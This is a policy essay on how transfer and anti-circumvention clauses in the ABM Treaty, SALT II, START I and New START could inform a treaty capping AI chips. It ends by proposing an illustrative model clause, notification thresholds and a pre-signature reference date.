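The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the missile defense treaty from SALT I, had the strictest wording. Article IX, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, barred each party from transferring ABM systems or their components to other states, or deploying them outside its own territory, for any reason. The two delegations also agreed that the article covered technical descriptions and blueprints "specially worked out" for building such systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Otherwise a party could have sent an ally the plans to build a system itself.

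On 18 April 1972, five weeks before the signing, the American delegation announced that Article IX set no precedent for offensive arms. It called their transfer "a far more complex issue" that might need a different solution. The delegation gave no reason, but the likely one is that Britain was already buying its submarine missiles from the United States, whereas no ally had American missile defenses. AI chips are like the submarine missiles in this respect, since allies already buy them in large numbers.

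### How SALT II ended up with a general duty

The Soviet Union wanted a ban on transfers in SALT II as well. During Ford's presidency, the joint draft had articles on both transfer and circumvention, and an American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library proposed deleting both and postponing the issues. Under Carter, the United States kept refusing Soviet requests for a specific ban.

European governments cared about the outcome because they hoped to buy American cruise missiles, or the technology to build their own. Their worries became public at a NATO meeting in December 1977, according to *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold technology from them. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance added that the planned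 limits on cruise missiles would end with the three-year protocol.

The Europeans were only briefly reassured. They expected the Soviets to demand an extension of the protocol in return for starting SALT III. Kurt Birrenbach, a West German politician, called the prospect of getting the missiles after three years "highly doubtful". Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had confirmed on 22 December 1978 that the limits on ground-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles would expire with the protocol. But Vance still wanted the main treaty to define cruise missiles as air-launched ones only. He feared that the Soviets could later argue that a general definition automatically applied to any new limits on the other kinds.

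By January 1979 the two sides had agreed to include a general duty but had not agreed on what it meant. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who had become a leading critic of the talks, thought it would appear to ban significant transfers of the limited weapons to third countries, but he found its effect on components and technology unclear. The Soviets reportedly read it as covering components, blueprints and directly relevant technology, which would have made it almost as strict as the 1972 ban.

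Article XII of the signed *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) commits each party not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner." The one-sentence article names no weapon and no forbidden act. This breadth was useful to both governments, because Moscow could read the article as a ban on transfers while Washington assured its allies that it was not.

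In late June 1979, after SALT II was signed, the United States told NATO's council in a formal statement that Article XII only made explicit a duty that every state has under any treaty it joins, and that it added nothing to the treaty's specific limits. It also promised that SALT II would not affect existing cooperation with allies or prevent cooperation in modernizing their forces. The United States would continue to decide requests for weapons and technology case by case. The allies needed these promises because they had no say in the text. The WEU Council (1979), which spoke for a group of Western European states, had pointed out in March that SALT II was a bilateral agreement.

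Nobody settled which reading was right. In July 1980, a few months after promising to observe the unratified treaty, Carter agreed to sell Trident submarine missiles to Britain. The sale is consistent with the American reading of Article XII but hard to reconcile with the reported Soviet one, because SALT II limited launchers for such missiles.

### The exemption that protected Trident

In the First Agreed Statement to START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, the parties promised not to transfer strategic offensive arms limited by the treaty to third states (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements*). The promise did not apply to "patterns of cooperation, including obligations" that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed. The same exception applied to Article XVI, which barred the parties from taking on conflicting international obligations,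 so it protected the agreement behind the Trident sale as well as the missile transfers.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the two governments acknowledged only one such pattern, between the United States and Britain. By then Britain had chosen the newer Trident II. In a formal statement on 9 December 1989, the Americans told the Soviets that they would sell Britain the missile, support it, and let Britain use American test facilities. They would also store Britain's undeployed missiles at King's Bay, Georgia, and prepare them for issue. Britain's first Trident submarine did not go on patrol until 1994, so an exemption limited to missiles already delivered would not have covered Britain's Trident missiles.

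The negotiators also had to decide which tests were American. Britain could put any number of warheads on its missiles without changing the number START I attributed to the American version. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator added that any intercontinental or submarine-launched missile fired from American soil would count as American, while launches from British submarines would concern only Britain. The Soviet chief negotiator said his government was satisfied with these assurances. The Soviets therefore accepted in a binding text much of what the Americans had told NATO unilaterally in 1979, and in return got the ban they had wanted in SALT II. The parties also had to notify each other of exempt transfers.

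New START kept this arrangement. Its Article XIII bans transfers of treaty-limited arms to third parties, sends ambiguous cases to a consultative commission, and exempts patterns of cooperation that existed when the treaty was signed.

An exemption for existing "patterns of cooperation" would be dangerous in a chip treaty because it could cover more chips than the ban does. In START I, the exemption covered one relationship and one kind of missile. But American cloud companies already place chips in dozens of countries, and the UAE could claim that its reported import limit of 500,000 chips a year is an existing pattern.

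### Five ways to move chips after signature

The table compares the wordings by applying each to chips. The treaties governed only states, so a company's acts are treated here as its government's, and a sale to a foreign company as a transfer to that company's state. The United States is assumed to have a cap and Britain none. Each entry in the last three columns shows whether the clause would forbid the move.

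| Move after signature | Rules under which the chips would not count toward the United States | ABM Treaty, Article IX | SALT II, Article XII | START I and New START transfer bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company sells 100,000 chips to a British company, which takes them to Britain and uses them | Host, owner, parent, user | Yes | Yes, on the reported Soviet reading | Yes, unless exempt |
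| An American company ships 100,000 of its own chips to Britain | Host | Yes | Arguable | No |
| An American company leases 100,000 chips in Virginia to a British company for five years | User | Unclear | Arguable | Unclear |
| An American developer rents 100,000 chips that a British company already owns in Britain | Host, owner, parent | No | Arguable | No |
| An American company moves its headquarters to Britain and leaves its 100,000 chips in Virginia | Parent | No | Arguable | No |

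Under the American reading of Article XII, every entry in the SALT II column would be "no" unless another provision of the treaty already forbade the move. A chip treaty that copied the article without settling its meaning would therefore cover either all five moves or none.

The transfer bans are clearer but too narrow, because they apply only when someone hands over an object, and neither leasing chips nor renting them over a network requires that. The transfer bans in START I and New START would also not have covered a company that shipped its own chips abroad, although both treaties separately banned permanently basing the weapons they limited outside national territory.

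The bans are too broad in another way, because a literal copy of Article IX would end the chip trade with allies. Even a sale of new Nvidia chips to a British hospital would be a transfer to another state. The agreed statement on blueprints could also stop American designers from sending their plans to factories in Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

### A model clause

A chip treaty could let companies sell and move chips but still count them toward the original country's total. No government appears to have proposed a clause like the one below, and its numbers are only illustrative. In it, an uncapped state has no ceiling under the treaty, and a company's state is the home state of its ultimate parent.

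1. A party shall not use another state, or a company of another state, to escape its ceiling.
2. Chips that count toward a party on or after the reference date stay in its total if their holder sells them to a company of an uncapped state, moves them to such a state, leases them to such a company for more than a year (including renewals), or comes under a parent there. They leave the total when inspectors confirm their destruction or when another state adds them to its own capped total.
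3. New chips that a party's companies install in an uncapped state count toward the party. So does the computing power that its companies rent there, averaged over each month, if a customer and its affiliates rent more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. No chip counts toward two parties at once, and if two have a claim, it counts toward the user's.
4. A party gives 30 days' notice of any move of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Once its smaller moves add up to 50,000 in a year, it reports all of them.
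5. Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not cover deliveries under contracts that companies signed before the reference date, if the parties list the contracts in an annex with quantities and delivery dates.
6. Either party may refer a move to a consultative commission. The chips stay in the total until the commission decides.

Suppose the United States is exactly at a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents. If an American company sells 100,000 H100s to a British company, the American total stays at 10 million, so the seller can't buy replacements without putting the country 100,000 over its cap. A British company that buys new chips directly from Nvidia for British customers adds nothing to the American total. A rival that objected to that growth would need something like the right the Soviets claimed in 1972 to match allied submarines.

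If the American company ships its own chips to Britain, paragraph 2 keeps them in the American total. Paragraph 3 covers the more likely case, in which the company lets its old chips wear out at home and installs new ones in Britain. In the earlier permit example, companies would save nothing by building abroad, because each chip there would still need a permit. The five-year lease of chips in Virginia doesn't change the American total either.

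The rental is the hardest move to cover. If the American developer rents 60,000 of the British company's 100,000 chips for a whole month, the American total rises by 60,000 and the other 40,000 count toward no one. Counting rented chips this way requires the same rental records as a user rule, though only for large customers in uncapped states, and the British company would have no treaty duty to supply them.

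The clause only delays the effect of a change of parent. If a company with 300,000 chips moves its headquarters to Britain, those chips stay in the American total until they wear out, but their replacements would belong to a British company and would not count toward it. The treaty could treat the company as American for five years after the move, but the United States would be responsible for chips bought by a company that no longer had to follow its orders. It would have to offset them by cutting other companies' allowances. That is harsh, but it would give the United States a good reason to set conditions before a large company left.

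A clause against moving chips to allies needs its own attribution rule. This rule applies the parent and user rules to states outside the cap, whatever rule the treaty uses for states inside it. A general promise not to evade the cap isn't enough, because the parties must first know which chips abroad count toward each country's total.

### Proving intent

Circumvention usually implies a purpose, and governments can easily deny having one. This problem arose when Moscow promised not to use its Backfire bomber as a strategic weapon. The Heritage Foundation quotes John Lehman, an American critic of SALT, as objecting that such promises were "limitations of intent", which nobody could verify. A company that moves chips to Britain can likewise say it wants to be closer to its customers, and that may be true.

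Paragraphs 2 and 3 avoid the question of purpose because they depend only on what happened to the chips. Paragraph 1 still depends on purpose, so the parties should use it to start a consultation over a scheme the drafters didn't foresee, not to declare a breach automatically. Without paragraph 1, lawyers would look for a sixth kind of move that the clause doesn't cover. If it were the only provision, the parties would again face the two readings of Article XII.

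### Ordinary trade and the allies' complaint

Most moves abroad would have nothing to do with a cap, and the model clause does not treat them as bad faith. But each chip that an American company installs in an uncapped country still uses up American allowance. This would constrain a country short of electricity at home the most, and it would reasonably ask for a higher ceiling.

Allies would also complain, as the Europeans did over cruise missiles, because American cloud companies would have less room to build in their countries and nobody would have consulted the allies. They could remedy this by accepting ceilings of their own. Chips in Britain, for example, would move from the American total to the British one once Britain counted them. The missile treaties never gave allies this reason to join. Small allies might still find the ceiling they were offered too low.

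Notification thresholds would keep routine business from overwhelming the treaty body. START I used two such thresholds for heavy bombers, which its parties could station abroad temporarily. A party had to inform the other if any bomber stayed longer than 30 days, and within 48 hours if it had more than 30 abroad at once. Similarly, the model clause has one threshold for a single move and another for the yearly sum of small ones. Without the yearly threshold, a hundred companies could each move 999 H100-equivalents and take almost 100,000 out of the country without notice.

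### Who decides the doubtful cases

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, and SALT II gave it the task of considering compliance questions and ambiguous situations. According to the American introduction to the ABM Treaty, whenever the United States raised a question, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. This makes the process sound quicker than it was. American officials first complained about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983, and the Soviet government did not agree to dismantle it until 1989. Most AI chips installed at the start of a dispute that long would have worn out before it ended.

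The commission also could not save SALT II. Before Reagan abandoned its limits, he declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment to observe them, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. A body on which each side has a veto can clear up misunderstandings but can't force either side to comply. Paragraph 6 therefore matters more for chips than the commission's ability to persuade, because it keeps disputed chips in the total while the commission discusses them. A rival could abuse it by referring every American chip transfer to the commission and refusing to settle any. A deadline of perhaps 90 days, followed by a decision from neutral arbitrators, would limit this.

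The commission would have trouble getting facts from a country outside the treaty. START I's parties accepted that clarifications might include visits outside their own territory, but the treaty gave them no right to make such visits. An American seller could require its British buyer to admit inspectors as a condition of the sale, but nobody could impose that condition on chips the buyer already had.

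### Choosing the reference date

If the clause applied only from the day of signing, companies would have a strong incentive to move chips before then. SALT II took more than six years to negotiate, longer than most AI chips last. Suppose the American total is 11 million H100-equivalents when talks begin, and the parties agree two years later on a cap of 10 million. If American companies sell or move 1 million to Britain in the meantime, the United States can sign and declare 10 million without retiring any chips. If the clause applies from a date before the talks began, that 1 million still counts toward the American total, and the United States has to retire 1 million H100-equivalents to meet the cap.

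In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement from the date of signature, without waiting for ratification. This covered the period between signature and ratification, but not the period before signature. A chip treaty would need a similar commitment as well as an early reference date.

Other arms treaties have used dates earlier than their signing, mostly to exempt certain weapons. SALT II exempted certain aircraft from some restrictions if the parties had used them for cruise missile tests before 7 March 1979, about three months before the signing. New START defined air-launched cruise missiles by tests or deployments after 31 December 1986. According to the American analysis of that treaty, posted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the date was chosen to exclude the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that had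 been tested from an aircraft before then. Each side in a chip negotiation would similarly look for a date that suited its own companies.

Companies may move chips as soon as they hear rumors of talks, which is a reason to set the cutoff date earlier, perhaps a year before any announcement. But inspectors would have to work out who held which chips on that day from sales records, customs declarations and company accounts, which get less reliable with age. Going back five years would achieve little, because most of the chips from that time would already be scrap. The parties would also be counting trades that were lawful when companies made them. Announcing the date before the talks open, even if the ceilings take years to settle, would at least warn companies that later moves won't reduce their country's total.
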